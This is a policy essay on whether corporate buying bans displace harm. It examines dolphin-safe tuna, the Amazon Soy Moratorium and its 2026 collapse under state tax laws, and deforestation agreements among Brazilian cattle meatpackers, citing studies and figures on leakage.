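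The canners' decision put pressure on the remaining boat owners. The Holmes Report's *Dolphin safe fishermen endangered* (1991) criticized the press for celebrating the decision and mostly ignoring its effect on American fishermen. By 1995 no American boat was setting nets around dolphins to catch tuna.

Boats from other countries continued to set their nets around dolphins. These dolphin sets catch almost only yellowfin, so a fleet that relies on them has a high share of yellowfin in its catch. The table shows purse-seine catches by national fleet in 2025, from *The Tuna Fishery in the Eastern Pacific Ocean in 2025* (2026) by the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), the treaty body that manages the region's tuna.

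| Fleet | All tuna (tonnes) | Yellowfin (tonnes) | Yellowfin share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 213,092 | 197,690 | 93% |
| Venezuela | 62,663 | 57,159 | 91% |
| Panama | 137,379 | 57,242 | 42% |
| Ecuador | 392,795 | 93,388 | 24% |
| United States | 53,528 | 6,720 | 13% |

The fishery as a whole made 11,646 dolphin sets in 2010 and 11,175 in 2025. The 2025 sets caught 264,011 tonnes of yellowfin, 59 percent of the purse-seine yellowfin catch.

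There is less evidence on who bought the fish. In December 1990 a campaigner from Earth Island Institute, one of the groups behind the boycott, told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that Italian canneries were buying up cheap yellowfin from dolphin sets. One would expect a low price after the biggest American buyers stopped buying it, but this is one remark from an interested party. In 2025 Mexican ports took in 194,658 tonnes of yellowfin, almost as much as Mexican boats caught. Most of it therefore probably goes to Mexican canneries, although landing figures don't show where people eat the tuna.

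Judging by purchases alone, the outcome looks a lot like reshuffling. American canners switched to other tuna, and buyers elsewhere bought the tuna caught by setting nets around dolphins.

### The canners' policy and the law

Federal law backed the canners' policy within a year. Later in 1990, Congress created a dolphin-safe label that could be used only for tuna from trips with no dolphin sets. The United States banned tuna imports from Mexico in February 1991 and later extended embargoes to eleven more countries. A 1992 law prohibited American companies from handling tuna from dolphin sets, so a canner that regretted the pledge could not simply have gone back to its old suppliers.

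These measures gave foreign fleets different incentives. Import rules that Congress passed in 1984 and 1988 required foreign boats to keep their dolphin kill rate comparable to that of American boats, which a country could do by releasing dolphins more carefully. The canners' policy and the label excluded tuna from dolphin sets even if every dolphin escaped unhurt. The canners' policy alone therefore gave a Mexican captain a reason to stop making dolphin sets or find another customer, but not to release dolphins more carefully.

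Mexico fought the American measures for decades. A trade panel ruled in its favour on the embargo in 1991, but the ruling never took formal effect. In 2008 Mexico challenged the dolphin-safe label at the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the United States several times and in 2017 authorised Mexico to impose sanctions worth $163 million a year. The organisation accepted the label in 2018, after the United States tightened the rules for tuna from other oceans. The label's definition of dolphin-safe has not changed, and Mexican tuna still faces restrictions on carrying the label in American shops (Ebersole, 2021, *How 'dolphin safe' is canned tuna, really?*).

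### A limit for every boat

In 1992 the fishing nations, including Mexico and Venezuela, signed the voluntary La Jolla Agreement. A binding treaty replaced it in 1999, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program. Both set a yearly limit on dolphin deaths for each boat. An observer on board counts the deaths, and a boat that reaches its limit must stop setting its net around dolphins. Every purse seiner that can carry more than 363 tonnes of fish must have an observer. A panel of governments, industry representatives and environmental groups reviews apparent violations, but only the country where the boat is registered can punish them.

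A single quota for the whole fleet would have recreated the shared-resource problem, since careful captains would lose fishing time because of careless ones. With individual limits, captains bear the consequences of their own mistakes. Ballance and colleagues consider this individual accountability one of the main reasons for the programme's success. The fleet-wide ceiling is now 5,000 dolphin deaths a year, according to IATTC's *Review of Dolphin Mortality Limits (DMLs) for 2025 and 2026* (2026), and the programme allocated 107 full-year limits of 45 dolphins each for 2025.

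Dolphin deaths are far below the ceiling. IATTC puts them at about 132,000 in 1986 and 859 in 2024, when 96 percent of dolphin sets killed or seriously injured no dolphins. IATTC's *Revision de los Limites de Mortalidad de Delfines LMD para 2025 2026* gives 942 deaths for 2025. The early counts are less certain because observers covered fewer sets. *Ecosystem Considerations* (Fuller, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that observers covered only about 46 percent of purse-seine sets in 1993, around 80 percent on average from 1994 to 2008, and nearly all since 2009.

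### Who deserves the credit

IATTC attributes the fall in dolphin deaths to the two agreements that it helps to run. Phillips, in *25th Anniversary of Dolphin Safe Tuna*, credits Earth Island's campaign, starting from a baseline of 80,000 to 100,000 deaths a year in the late 1980s. The timing can't show which explanation is right, because deaths fell most steeply in the early 1990s, and the canners' policy, the embargoes and the La Jolla Agreement all date from 1990 to 1992.

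Yearly dolphin deaths are the number of dolphin sets multiplied by the deaths per set, and the canners' policy could directly reduce only the number of sets. In 2025 the fleet made 11,175 sets, with 0.08 deaths per set. If it made twice as many sets in 1986, an assumption generous to the policy, halving the number would have cut deaths from 132,000 to 66,000. The rest of the fall, to 942, must come from fewer deaths per set. Under this assumption, a set in 1986 killed about six dolphins on average, some 70 times as many as in 2025.

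Nearly all of the lasting improvement came from crews releasing dolphins more successfully, which is what the boat limits reward. Reversing the boat and using finer mesh were already common in the 1970s, yet deaths still climbed to 133,000 in 1986, so the equipment alone can't explain the improvement. Crews got better at using it. Dolphins get trapped when the net folds over itself or its sides collapse together. In 1986 the net folded in 22 percent of dolphin sets and its sides collapsed in 29 percent. By 2019 each happened in 1.1 percent of sets.

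Ballance and colleagues think the foreign fleets accepted limits and observers to get access to the American market. Canners, retailers and Congress had closed that market together, so the campaign probably deserves a good part of the credit for getting governments to negotiate. How much is unclear, because Congress was threatening embargoes before the canners acted.

The exchange was never completed. Several governments expected the United States to accept tuna from any set in which no dolphin died, and in 2002 the Commerce Department tried to change the label accordingly. Environmental groups sued, and in 2004 a federal court ordered the government to keep the old definition. Despite fears that the other countries would lose interest in the agreement, they stayed, and dolphin deaths have remained at around a thousand a year. In 2017 four companies that represent over 90 percent of Mexico's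 yellowfin and skipjack industry gained another route to buyers who care about sustainability when the Marine Stewardship Council, which runs the best-known label for sustainable fish, certified their fishery, including its dolphin sets.

Whether the harm leaked therefore depends on whether the campaign aimed to stop dolphin deaths or the practice of chasing and netting dolphins. Deaths fell by more than 99 percent across all fleets, so any displacement cannot have cancelled much of that gain, but most of the chasing and netting continues under other flags.

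That practice may do harm that observers don't see. Around 2000, the average northeastern spotted dolphin was chased about ten times and captured about three times a year. Many nursing females in the nets had no calf with them, and if the missing calves died, about 14 percent more calves died than observers counted. By 1993 the northeastern spotted dolphin population had fallen to an estimated 19 percent of its original size, and the eastern spinner dolphin population to 44 percent. Surveys up to 2000 did not find the expected recovery of 4 percent a year. Surveys in 2003 and 2006 were more encouraging but too imprecise to confirm a recovery, and no full survey has followed.

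### The cost to other species

Crews that stop setting nets around dolphins can look for tuna that swim on their own or gather under floating objects. Today 97 percent of the floating objects that large boats use are rafts or buoys that fishermen put out to attract tuna. The harm these methods do to other animals is a drawback of the switch, but it is not leakage in the strict sense because the campaign aimed to protect dolphins.

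Young tuna are the clearest example. In 1990, Reason noted that the canners were already turning to skipjack, a smaller species, and young yellowfin. According to IATTC, yellowfin from dolphin sets averaged 26 to 28 kilograms in 2025, while those caught around floating objects averaged 2 to 4 kilograms. A tonne of yellowfin is therefore fewer than 40 fish from dolphin sets, or roughly 230 to 430 fish from floating objects, most of which are too young to have bred.

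Large purse seiners also catch most of their sharks at floating objects. Fuller and colleagues report that the seiners caught 737 tonnes of silky shark in 2025, compared with a long-run average of 551. Longline boats, which fish with baited hooks, reported an average of about 9,000 tonnes a year between 2006 and 2024, so purse seines are a minor part of this species' problem. Sea turtles also mostly end up in nets around floating objects, but crews release nearly all of them alive, and observers recorded no turtle deaths on large purse seiners in 2025. Ray catches, by contrast, are highest in sets on free-swimming tuna and lowest at floating objects.

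The dolphin-safe policy explains at most part of the fishing at floating objects. Sets on floating objects rose from 8,831 in 2010 to 16,407 in 2025, while the number of dolphin sets hardly changed, so the recent growth did not come from boats abandoning dolphins. The policy may have mattered more in the early 1990s, when fishermen in the region began putting out their own floating objects just after the American market had closed to tuna caught with dolphins. But boats might have adopted these objects anyway, because they are a good way to catch skipjack, which made up most of the tuna caught at them in 2025.

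## Soy from the Brazilian Amazon

In 2006, Brazil's soy traders made a promise comparable to the American tuna canners' policy. Congress had backed the canners' policy with a law within a year. Brazil's federal government later endorsed the traders' promise, but some of the main soy-growing states eventually passed laws against it. Most traders withdrew from the promise in January 2026. By then, researchers had estimated how much forest it had saved and how much clearing it had pushed elsewhere.

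### From a Greenpeace report to a buying ban

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report that linked three American commodity traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of clearing in the Amazon. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020) report in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* that by July two trade associations, together responsible for 90 percent of the trade in soy grown in the rainforest, had announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land there. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, attribute the ban to threats of boycotts and damage to the traders' reputations. The parties renewed it for a year or two at a time until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely.

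The ban, known as the Amazon Soy Moratorium, at first covered land cleared after 24 July 2006. The parties later moved the cutoff to 22 July 2008 to match the 2012 revision of the Forest Code, Brazil's main law on clearing private land, which let in soy from forest cleared between the two dates. The pact was still stricter than the law. Farmers in the Amazon must preserve 80 percent of their land but may clear the rest, according to *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (Sá Pessoa, 2026). The traders refused soy from any land cleared after the cutoff, even if the clearing was legal.

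A working group of traders, environmental groups and government agencies ran the monitoring. Each year it commissioned satellite maps of the soy fields in the Amazon and compared them with the government's maps of deforestation. It checked municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy and, within them, cleared patches larger than 25 hectares, as Rausch explains in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*. These municipalities held 98 percent of the soy area in the 2018/19 season. When the group found soy on recently cleared land, it looked up the farm in a public register of rural properties and put it on a list that traders had to consult before buying. Farmers could still clear forest for cattle without being listed, as long as they planted no soy there.

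### Soy spread onto old farmland

Before the soy moratorium, about 30 percent of the growth in soy area in the Amazon came directly from forest. Afterwards the figure was about 1 percent, according to Holly Gibbs of the University of Wisconsin, quoted in Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015). The working group found 64,316 hectares of soy that broke the rules, or 1.4 percent of the soy grown in the rainforest region.

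The area planted with soy in the Amazon still more than tripled while the pact was in force, mostly on former pasture. Growers had plenty of room to expand, since Rausch and colleagues estimate that 9.7 to 15 million hectares of suitable land had been cleared before the cutoff. Almost none of the new fields replaced standing forest. DW's *Brazil's soy giants clear way for deforestation* (2026) is therefore wrong to present the expansion, 7.28 million hectares since 2008, as evidence that forest clearing for soy increased despite the pact.

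The committed buyers handled so much of the crop that growers had few other places to sell soy from newly cleared land, so the commitment did more than reshuffle purchases. Growers responded by planting on old pasture instead. It is harder to say what happened to the cattle that had grazed there, since their owners might have cleared forest to replace the pasture.

### Separating the pact from government policy

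The fall from 30 percent to 1 percent is a before-and-after comparison, and the federal government was cracking down on deforestation during the same years. Annual clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84 percent between 2004 and 2012, a decline that began two years before the traders acted.

To isolate the pact's effect, Heilmayr and colleagues used the fact that it applied only to soy and only in the rainforest. Most federal measures applied throughout the Legal Amazon, an administrative region that includes the rainforest and part of the Cerrado. Deforestation of soy-suitable land fell on both sides of the boundary between the rainforest and the Cerrado, but it fell more in the rainforest. The table gives the share of forest cleared each year.

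| Soy-suitable land | Before the pact | 2006 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon rainforest | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Cerrado inside the Legal Amazon | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Cerrado outside the Legal Amazon | 2.8% | 2.0% |

They also used land that is unsuitable for soy, where the pact should have had little effect. This adds a third comparison to the usual difference-in-differences method:

effect = (A_soy − A_other) − (C_soy − C_other)

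Each term is the change in the annual deforestation rate after 2006. A stands for the Amazon rainforest and C for the Cerrado inside the Legal Amazon. In the rainforest, the rate fell by 0.98 percentage points more on soy-suitable land than on other land. In the Cerrado, it fell by 0.42 points more, probably because public enforcement or market changes affected soy farmers more than ranchers. Subtracting the Cerrado figure from the rainforest figure leaves 0.56 points. The full estimate, which also controls for differences between municipalities and for economic conditions, is 0.66 points, plus or minus 0.32.

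By this estimate, the pact reduced deforestation on soy-suitable land in the rainforest by 35 percent (±16 percentage points) over its first decade, or about 1.8 million hectares (±0.9 million). This reduction was about a quarter of the total fall in deforestation on that land.

The pact also depended on the government, because the traders needed its satellite data and property records to apply their penalty. In areas that the working group did not monitor and where farms were not on the public register, the estimated reduction was 0.16 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In areas with both, it was 1.53 points. Registration without the pact had no detectable effect.

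### A simulation of where the clearing went

Heilmayr and colleagues could compare places near each other, but they could not rule out leakage through national or world markets. *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) used an economic model to study this kind of leakage. Kansas State University described the simulated leakage abroad as insignificant, but the model's estimate of leakage within Brazil is much higher.

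The model links markets for land, labour, crops and livestock in Brazil with those in ten other countries and regions. Villoria and colleagues used it to simulate the years 2011 to 2016 twice, first with no pact and then with forest closed to farming wherever the pact's signatories bought at least 75 percent of the soy that a municipality exported. The difference between the two runs is the pact's estimated effect. Closing the forest makes farmland scarcer and raises its rent. Farmers can respond by getting more from each hectare, converting pasture or clearing forest in a municipality that remains open. Changes in crop prices pass some of the pressure on to other countries.

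| Change in forest clearing, 2011 to 2016 | Hectares |
|---|---|
| Avoided where the pact applied | 409,000 |
| Displaced within Brazil | 215,000 |
| Net saving in Brazil | 194,000 |
| Displaced to other countries | about 13,000 |
| Net saving worldwide | about 180,000 |

The leakage rate within Brazil is 215,000 divided by 409,000, or 53 percent. Leakage abroad adds about 3 percent. The study's abstract gives a domestic range of 43 to 50 percent for existing and proposed policies, but the results section reports 53 percent for the moratorium.

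The high domestic rate is mainly due to the pact's limited coverage. Only 10 percent of Brazil's forest lay in municipalities where the signatories had at least 75 percent of the market. The pact covered 90 percent of the Amazon soy trade, but that share overstates how much forest it could protect. Much of the forest was in places where the signatories bought little or no soy, so ranchers and farmers could clear it without losing an important customer.

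The 75 percent threshold is an assumption. If committed traders buy only part of a municipality's crop, a farmer with soy from cleared land can sell to someone else, though this gets harder as the committed traders' share rises. Nobody knows when it becomes too hard to be worth trying. Villoria and colleagues also tried a 50 percent threshold and one that required only the presence of a committed buyer, and the pact still produced a net saving worldwide.

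The model simplifies the pact in two other ways that affect the leakage estimate. It treats covered forest as closed to all farming, although the pact barred only soy. It also treats forest below the threshold as entirely open, even where signatories bought 60 or 70 percent of the crop and would have refused soy from new clearings. This second simplification probably makes displacement within the Amazon look easier than it was.

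### Why little clearing moved abroad

In the simulation, when Brazil grew less soy, Bolivia, Paraguay and Argentina together lost less than 2,000 extra hectares of forest, although farmers there might be expected to clear land to make up for the lost production. The rest of the world lost about 11,000 extra hectares.

Trade patterns explain this. China bought 68 percent of world soy exports in 2017 and 2018, and 93 percent of its imports came from Brazil and the United States. Bolivia and Paraguay sold mainly to the European Union. If Brazilian soy becomes scarcer, Chinese buyers therefore turn first to American farmers, who can plant soy on land that already grows other crops. In the simulation, these farmers clear fewer than 150 hectares of extra forest, although Villoria and colleagues warn that prairies and wetlands could suffer.

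A 3 percent leakage rate abroad is therefore specific to soy and to the trade of the 2010s. Oil palm has no equivalent of the American Midwest, because it grows mostly in climates that also support tropical forest. The soy trade has also changed. DW reports that China now gets 70 percent of its soy from Brazil and 21 percent from the United States, after trade conflicts in 2018 and 2025. If tariffs or politics keep Chinese buyers away from American soy, less of any shortfall will be made up on old farmland in Iowa, and more might be made up by clearing forest.

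### If Europe or China had set the rule

Villoria and colleagues used the same model to test three wider policies that were not in effect at the time. The first adds the pledges that individual traders had made for all of Brazil but not yet carried out. The second requires every company exporting Brazilian soy to the European Union to stop buying from newly cleared land, and the third requires the same of companies exporting to China.

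| Policy | Net saving in Brazil (hectares) | Net saving worldwide (hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium alone | 194,000 | 180,000 |
| Moratorium and traders' wider pledges | 306,000 | 288,000 |
| Companies exporting to the EU | 419,000 | 398,000 |
| Companies exporting to China | 429,000 | 408,000 |

The wider pledges raise the share of Brazil's forest under restriction from 10 to 13 percent and lower domestic leakage to 47 percent. The EU rule raises the share to 15 percent and lowers leakage to 43 percent. Leakage rates change only modestly, and most of the extra reduction in deforestation comes from restricting more forest. The EU rule would have reduced deforestation by about 9 percent in Brazil and about 2 percent worldwide.

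In the model, a European rule achieves almost as much as a Chinese one, although the EU buys far less of Brazil's soy. Between 2011 and 2017, China's share of Brazil's soy exports rose from 68 to 82 percent, while the EU's fell from 18 to 9 percent. But most companies sold to both markets, and the model assumes that a company that must meet the rule for one customer meets it for all of them. Under that assumption, a European rule would cover companies that handle most of the soy.

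The assumption has some support. Keeping two streams of a bulk crop apart is expensive, as the industry found when it tried to separate genetically modified soy from conventional soy. Oberthür's campaign study also found less forest loss where targeted traders supplied less demanding markets. Still, Villoria and colleagues accept that traders might split their supply or give up European customers altogether. Europe's 9 percent could easily come from land cleared long ago, in which case the rule would only change who buys which soy. The EU result depends much more on this assumption about companies than on anything in the land-use model, and it becomes less reliable as the European share shrinks.

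### Did the clearing move to the Cerrado?

The most common complaint about the pact is that it saved the rainforest at the expense of the Cerrado savanna. Soy did expand into the Cerrado after 2006, often replacing native vegetation. This does not show that the pact caused the expansion, because farmers might have moved there anyway.

Heilmayr and colleagues looked for displacement in several ways. If growers had crossed the boundary to escape the pact, clearing should have risen most in the parts of the Cerrado closest to the rainforest. They found no statistically significant difference between nearer and more distant soy-suitable land. They also compared soy-suitable parts of the Cerrado with other parts after 2006 and found that deforestation had fallen by a similar amount or more in the soy-suitable parts.

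The first of these tests does not rule out leakage. The estimate is an increase of 0.28 percentage points a year on the nearer land, with a standard error of 0.20. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a decrease of 0.12 points to an increase of 0.68, and the upper end is about as large as the pact's whole direct effect in the rainforest. Growers could also have moved to distant savanna as readily as to the land next door, and a comparison of near and far land would not detect that.

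The simulation also gives the complaint only weak support. Villoria and colleagues place most of the displaced clearing in parts of the Amazon that the pact did not effectively cover. Their totals imply that about 44,000 of the 215,000 displaced hectares were outside both the Amazon and the Cerrado. Rausch and colleagues cite the simulation as evidence that some pressure may have moved to regions such as the Cerrado, but it does not show that most of it moved there.

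The clearest disagreement between the two studies is therefore about the less protected parts of the Amazon. The closest match in the satellite data is the land the working group did not monitor, where Heilmayr and colleagues estimate that deforestation fell by 0.22 points a year compared with the Cerrado (standard error 0.19). They also looked at locations that had not become soy fields by 2017, to see whether ranchers displaced by soy had moved into forest, and found no significant increase in deforestation in the rainforest or the nearby savanna. One possible reason is that the pact also discouraged ranchers from clearing forest hoping to sell the land for soy.

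Both studies could still be right. A displacement of 215,000 hectares over five years is 430 km² a year. Spread evenly over 1 million km² of forest, less than a quarter of Brazil's Amazon biome, it would raise the annual deforestation rate by 0.04 percentage points. The test on unmonitored land has a margin of error of almost 0.4 percentage points, so it would miss this increase. The satellite comparisons make a large, concentrated leak unlikely, at least close to the boundary, but they can't exclude the thin, widespread leakage that the model predicts. Domestic leakage may well have been below 53 percent, given how the model treats municipalities under the threshold, but nobody has measured it.

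Extending the pact to the Cerrado would have addressed the complaint directly. In the simulation, the traders' wider pledges would have saved a net 39,000 hectares there over five years, or about 8,000 a year. Soterroni and colleagues had earlier projected about 120,000 a year for 2020 to 2050. Much of the difference arises because they applied the rule across the whole Cerrado, while Villoria and colleagues counted only places where committed traders dominated. Company pledges covered less than half of the Cerrado's soy exports, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to what the traders could have achieved alone.

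### How the pact ended

Soy growers had objected to the pact for years. In 2019 their association, Aprosoja, joined members of President Bolsonaro's government in attacking it as an undemocratic breach of the Forest Code. The traders kept buying under the same rules. In 2024 Mato Grosso, one of the leading soy states, passed a law that changed the traders' position.

The law denies tax incentives and public land to companies that join agreements stricter than Brazilian environmental law, but it does not prohibit the agreements. Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão enacted similar laws, and Pará and Goiás had bills pending in July 2026, according to *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation* (Bouças, 2026). *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória* (Machado da Costa, 2026) links the rule to R$4.7 billion for the traders that left the moratorium.

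Opponents of the Mato Grosso law challenged it in the Supreme Court. A justice suspended the law in December 2024, then partly reversed his decision the following April and let the clause on tax incentives take effect from 1 January 2026. Fachin (2025), another justice, recounts these rulings in his vote on the case.

Meanwhile the competition authority, Cade, was investigating whether the traders had acted as a cartel. *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium* (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026) reports that Cade called the pact anticompetitive in 2025. Cade also ordered the companies to suspend it, according to the transcript of a Senate hearing (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2026). On 5 November 2025 the Supreme Court suspended all such cases, including Cade's, until it could rule on the whole matter, according to the Assembleia Legislativa de Mato Grosso's notes to the state law.

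The major traders and their association, Abiove, withdrew from the pact in January 2026. The timing suggests the tax clause was decisive. By January the cartel case had been on hold for two months, while the threat to the companies' tax incentives had just become real. The cartel inquiry may still have made them less willing to defend the pact.

On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the main parts of the Mato Grosso and Rondônia laws. NovoEste's *Decisão do STF sobre leis que limitam incentivos da soja preocupa ONGs* (2026) adds that states must wait until the next tax year, or 90 days in special cases, before withdrawing a benefit. The court also declared the pact constitutional and ended all proceedings against it, including Cade's, as O Tempo's *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026) reports. Traders may therefore lawfully refuse soy from cleared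 land, but states may withdraw benefits from those that do. Abiove said the decision ended years of legal uncertainty but was unlikely to revive the pact, according to Mongabay's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026).

### What the end of the pact may cost

In July 2026, a month before the ruling, Rausch and colleagues projected in *Science* that the end of the pact would add 1.4 million hectares (± 0.67 million) of clearing in the Amazon by about 2035. That is about 17 percent of the area cleared there over the past decade.

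The projection builds on the earlier estimate by Heilmayr and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence that the pact worked. It also assumes that an effect measured between 2006 and 2016 would have continued at a similar strength. Two of its authors work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which took part in the Supreme Court case in support of the pact, and WWF-Switzerland funded some of the research. The article discloses the funding and both groups' roles in the case.

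The figure covers the whole Amazon but does not subtract any reduction in clearing elsewhere. If the pact pushed some clearing to other regions, ending it should reduce clearing there. Applying the simulation's combined leakage rate of 56 percent in reverse would lower the projected 1.4 million hectares to a net 0.6 million or so worldwide. This calculation is rough because the leakage rate comes from a different period, and because part of the simulated displacement was within the Amazon, so the projection may already account for some of it.

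In response, Aprosoja told Bouças that deforestation alerts in the Amazon fell by 37.5 percent between August 2025 and May 2026, and that the first half of 2026 had the fewest alerts for that period in a decade. The growers also objected that the projection includes illegal clearing, although Brazil has not relaxed its laws against it.

Alerts did fall, but this is little evidence for or against the projection, which concerns how much more forest farmers will clear without the pact than with it. Better public enforcement can reduce deforestation even if losing the pact keeps it higher than it would otherwise have been. Only five of the ten months came after the traders began to leave. Farmers often use cleared land as pasture before planting soy, so a change in what they expect to sell may take years to show. Eduardo Vanin, a soy analyst quoted by DW, does not predict a dramatic spike in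 deforestation, though he thinks the exit will make it easier to clear forest.

The growers' argument about the role of government is stronger. Rausch and colleagues themselves expect the loss of the pact to matter most when public enforcement is weak. If enforcement stays strong, the increase could be well below 1.4 million hectares. But the Forest Code would still permit farmers to clear 9.1 million hectares of private forest suitable for soy. The Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *Science vs politics* (2026) describes modelling in which even rigorous enforcement of the Code fails to prevent half of the deforestation that agriculture would otherwise cause in Brazil by 2050.

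### Producers who could vote against the traders' rule

State legislators could target the few large soy traders as easily as Greenpeace had, because these companies depend on Brazilian states for their tax treatment as well as on foreign customers for their reputation. The growers, who had no brand for a campaign to attack, used their political influence where the soy was grown to make the commitment expensive for the companies that had signed it.

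Even with a leakage rate of 56 percent, the pact kept saving forest every year, but a political reversal stops that saving. It also puts at risk forest that the pact had already protected, since a farmer who left trees standing in 2015 can cut them down in 2027. Unless some other protection takes over, some of the deforestation counted as avoided is only postponed.

High coverage may have contributed to the reversal, although it was also the reason the pact worked. If only one buyer refuses their soy, growers can sell to another and have little reason to lobby the state government. When nearly all the big buyers refuse it, changing the law may be the only way left to sell it. Competitors who agree not to buy from certain suppliers also invite a cartel inquiry, while a company acting on its own policy does not. But the traders had this coverage from the beginning, and the pact survived for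 almost two decades, so coverage can't explain why it fell when it did. The European market's decline and the soy sector's growth may both have weakened the traders' reasons to resist.

Most growers may have had little to gain. Rausch and colleagues find that soy farms in the Amazon have only about 60,000 hectares of forest that their owners could still clear legally, less than 1 percent of the soy area. The same farms had 1.7 million hectares of old farmland where they could have planted soy under the pact. The pact had excluded another 739,000 hectares of suitable land, mostly on properties that grow no soy, even though the clearing was legal. Rausch and colleagues suspect that opposition came partly from people who profit from opening up new land. Aprosoja rejects this and says the pact took away lawful rights without compensation, especially from small and medium producers.

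Another weakness of the pact was that it penalised farmers for clearing forest but didn't pay them to keep it, so few growers had a financial reason to defend it when their own association attacked it. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in markets under the pact and in comparable markets nearby. They use this to answer the charge of price-fixing, but it also suggests that farmers who kept their forest earned no premium.

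Fourteen large European buyers, including the supermarket chains Lidl and Aldi, responded by saying they would stop buying soy products without full traceability. In June 2026 the United States Trade Representative cited the Mato Grosso law among the grounds for a 25 percent tariff on Brazil. Neither response restores the old bargain, because European customers buy only a small part of the crop, and growers can easily present a tariff imposed by Brazil's main competitor in soy as foreign interference.

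Most of the departing traders still have their own public commitments to reduce deforestation. Rausch and colleagues warn that without common monitoring, these commitments could end in reshuffling. The environment ministry already has the power to publish a list of farms that have not cleared land since 2008, which would replace part of the old monitoring system. Such a list protects forest only if companies with most of the market agree to buy from the farms on it, and in Mato Grosso they could lose their tax incentives for making such an agreement.

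## Cattle from the Brazilian Amazon

The soy moratorium did not cover cattle. Pasture occupies about 70 percent of the deforested land in the Amazon, according to *Halting the expansion of pasture in the Brazilian Amazon* by zu Ermgassen, Adami and colleagues. Oberthür found that campaigns against traders worked mainly by deterring clearing for pasture. Cattle are also harder to monitor than soy, which satellites can track by field, because a calf may live on several ranches before a slaughterhouse buys it.

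### Two agreements in one year

In May 2009 Greenpeace launched a campaign that used satellite images to link Brazilian beef companies to ranches that had cleared forest illegally. Retailers and brands, worried about their reputations, put pressure on the meatpackers. In October the four largest packers (JBS, Marfrig, Minerva and Bertin) signed a voluntary pact with Greenpeace, known as the G4 agreement. JBS later bought Bertin, and Minerva bought Marfrig's Amazon slaughterhouses in 2024.

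Federal prosecutors in the state of Pará were meanwhile suing ranchers who had cleared forest illegally and the slaughterhouses that bought from them. Gibbs, Munger and colleagues (2015), in *Did Ranchers and Slaughterhouses Respond to Zero-Deforestation Agreements in the Brazilian Amazon?*, report that the prosecutors also threatened litigation to get Brazilian retailers to boycott these slaughterhouses. In July 2009, slaughterhouses began signing legally binding settlements, known by their Portuguese initials as TACs, which other Amazon states later copied. Because a lawsuit can hurt a company even if shoppers don't know its name, the settlements reached unbranded slaughterhouses that Greenpeace could hardly have targeted.

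The G4 agreement bars purchases from ranches with any new clearing, while the settlements bar them only if the clearing was illegal. This makes little practical difference because few ranches have enough forest left to clear any of it legally. Both agreements require suppliers to join the public register of rural properties, which gives packers the boundaries they need to check a ranch against deforestation maps. Both also mention indirect suppliers, ranchers who sell to a packer's suppliers rather than directly to the packer, but the companies did little about them.

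### The ranches that sold to JBS

Gibbs, Munger and colleagues studied four JBS slaughterhouses in southeastern Pará, which handled 30 percent of the state's slaughter. They matched 79 percent of about 55,000 cattle purchases between October 2008 and December 2013 to mapped ranches, and so identified 2,723 direct suppliers. They compared these suppliers with the 37,071 other registered ranches within 10 kilometres of a supplier.

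Ranchers reacted quickly. Registered ranches' share of purchases rose from 2 percent in October 2009 to 96 percent at the end of 2013. Of the 56 JBS suppliers the researchers interviewed, 85 percent had registered in order to sell to JBS.

The share of JBS's suppliers that had recently cleared forest fell from 36 percent in 2009 to 4 percent in 2013. Deforestation was falling across the whole region, so this drop alone doesn't show that JBS had become more selective. Gibbs, Munger and colleagues therefore estimated how recent clearing affected a ranch's chance of selling to JBS, controlling for lasting differences between ranches and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. Clearing had no significant effect before the agreements, but by 2013 it cut the chance of a sale roughly in half.

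It is less certain that the agreements reduced deforestation by ranchers. The study compared 577 ranches that sold to JBS only after the agreements with 499 that sold only before them.

| | Sold only before | Sold only after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ranch under forest, 2009 | 21% | 15% |
| Forest cleared, 2006 to 2008 | 15.7% | 19.3% |
| Forest cleared, 2010 to 2012 | 4.5% | 2.4% |

Clearing fell by about 5.6 percentage points more on the newer suppliers' ranches. But these ranches had less forest to begin with, and about a third had almost none. JBS could therefore reduce deforestation among its suppliers partly by reshuffling, or choosing ranches whose owners had already finished clearing. Gibbs, Munger and colleagues leave open how much of the fall in clearing the agreements caused.

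### The forest around the slaughterhouses

Alix-Garcia and Gibbs (2017), in *Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage*, looked at forest across the whole region around each signatory's plants. The agreements reached different places at different times, as more packers signed and signatories bought plants from other owners. The study used these differences to estimate the agreements' effect on forests in Mato Grosso and Pará, with data from 2007 to 2015.

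By the end of 2014 there was no average effect on forest cover. Ranches that joined the property register early avoided about 6 percent of their deforestation, but forest loss on ranches that registered later rose enough to cancel the gain. If the clearing moved from the first group to the second, the leakage rate was about 100 percent.

Self-selection may explain some of this pattern. Ranchers who planned to clear forest had a good reason to delay registering, since registration would let packers see the clearing. If ranchers sorted themselves into the two groups this way, less clearing moved than the leakage rate suggests, but the agreements also prevented less of it, and the net effect is still zero.

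In a preliminary draft, Moffette and Gibbs find that the cattle agreements pushed ranching into areas where soy had previously expanded, and that the competition for land increased deforestation.

### One animal's route to the packer

Some ranches keep cattle from birth to slaughter, but many specialise in breeding, rearing or fattening. Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues report in *Brazil's cattle supply chain is contaminated with deforestation* that the average animal passes through three farms.

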